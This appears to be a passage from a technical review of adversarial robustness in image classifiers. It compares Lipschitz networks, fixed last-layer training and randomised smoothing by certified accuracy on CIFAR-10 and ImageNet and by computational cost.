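Some design choices raise robust accuracy without adding computation. Hu and colleagues varied the shape of LipNeXt on 400 ImageNet classes, keeping it at a billion weights. At a Euclidean budget of 1, certified accuracy was 28.6% with 8 layers, 30.0% with 32 and 28.9% with 128. The choice of activation mattered even less. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 108/255, the best activation reached 43.3% and the others 42.3% to 42.9%. The shifting step, which has no weights, mattered much more. Shifting a quarter of the channels gave 43.3%, compared with 32.2% for shifting none and 38.3% for shifting all. These results concern certified networks and may not hold for ordinary ones, where smooth activations raised accuracy by one or two points in adversarial training on ImageNet.

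Xu, Li and Yang changed only the last layer of an ordinary network. This layer normally learns one weight vector for each class. They set these vectors before training, at right angles to each other and with entries of equal size, and trained the rest of the network to place each image's features close to its class's vector. Training on clean images took a few minutes, while the adversarial methods they compared it with usually took hours.

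| Training, CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | DeepFool | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed last layer, clean images | 92.6% | 78.7% | 32.2% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | 79.4% | 48.4% | 48.7% | 43.0% |
| Fixed last layer, altered images added | 80.4% | 48.8% | 51.3% | 44.2% |

*Robust accuracy at a max-norm budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale.*

AutoAttack reduced the quick version's accuracy to zero, which suggests gradient masking, although the quick version did far better than adversarial training against PGD. Xu, Li and Yang still recommend it as a temporary defence where clean accuracy or computation matters more, but an attacker with the weights can download AutoAttack as easily as PGD.

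The version trained on altered images takes about as long as PGD training and beats it by 1.2 percentage points, a small gain from a single comparison. When the researchers varied the length of the fixed vectors, a setting they consider unimportant, accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 40.1% to 44.2%, though this version beat PGD training at six of the seven lengths they tried.

AutoAttack is a much harder test than most such designs faced at first, though it is not an adaptive attack, meaning one designed around a particular defence. A network with an earlier fixed last layer, by Tianyu Pang and others, had 55.0% accuracy under PGD in its original paper but 43.5% under AutoAttack.

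### Moving the cost to prediction time

Randomised smoothing turns almost any classifier into one that can certify its answers. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Moving the input slightly changes the mix of noisy copies only slightly, so a clear majority can't disappear at once. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies get the winning label, the certified radius is at least

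σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, a share of 60% certifies a radius of 0.13 and a share of 90% certifies 0.64.

The defender can only estimate p from a sample of copies, and must err on the low side to be safe. If all the copies get the same label, the defender can certify, with 99.9% confidence, a radius of 0.75 from 100 copies, 1.23 from 1,000, and 1.91 from 100,000. The first large tests on ImageNet used up to 100,000 copies per image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the computing time for this at more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images, or nearly two minutes each.

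Randomized smoothing can certify more images than a Lipschitz bound does. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, used 2,000 noisy copies per image and certified 56.1% of ImageNet images correctly at a budget of 0.14. At practically the same budget, 36/255, the largest LipNeXt reached 41.2% with one pass per image. LipNeXt's certificates are certain, though, while smoothing has a small probability of wrongly certifying an input.

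Training a classifier for smoothing takes little longer than ordinary training. The defender usually adds noise to the training images, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that existing faster versions of smoothing also rely on training with noise. The extra computation comes with every prediction. In the earlier example with 60,000 digits, 100 epochs and seven attack steps, adversarial training takes 42 million more pairs of passes than ordinary training, or 126 million forward passes if each pair counts as three. Smoothing with 2,000 copies adds 1,999 forward passes to each prediction, so its extra computation exceeds that of adversarial training after about 63,000 predictions. If the adversarial training uses a single attack step, this happens after about 9,000 predictions.

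| Forward passes per prediction | Digits, 7 attack steps | ImageNet, 3 attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,300 | 11,500 |
| 2,000 | 63,000 | 580,000 |
| 829 | 150,000 | 1.4 million |
| 51 | 2.5 million | 23 million |

*Number of predictions after which smoothing has taken more computation than adversarial training. Both columns assume 100 epochs, and the ImageNet column assumes 1.28 million training images.*

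A spam filter that checks a million messages a day would pass the 2,000-copy figure for digits within two hours, while a hospital that classifies a few scans a day might never reach it. Counter-Attack, which runs an attack on every incoming input, has the same drawback.

The last two rows of the table show a shortcut by Zargarbashi and colleagues. They replace the certificate with a test on one noisy copy, such as whether the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of unlabelled inputs. Choosing the label still takes 50 copies, which makes 51 passes in all. The test accepted 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. Running full smoothing on the images it rejected raised the share to 72% and the average number of passes to 829.

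However, the guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over future inputs, not for each individual input. An attacker can change the label of at most 5% of future inputs, on average, without the test detecting it, but an attacker who can choose which inputs to alter could look for that 5%.

Smoothing also slows attacks, because an attacker with the weights has to average the gradient over noisy copies too. If each of 100 attack steps uses 100 copies, attacking one digit takes 10,000 pairs of passes. Training takes 6 million, so the ratio of training passes to attack passes is 600, compared with 480,000 for adversarial training. Part of that drop comes from the attacker's extra work, and the rest from leaving the inner maximisation out of training. The ratio also excludes the extra passes that the defender now makes for every prediction.
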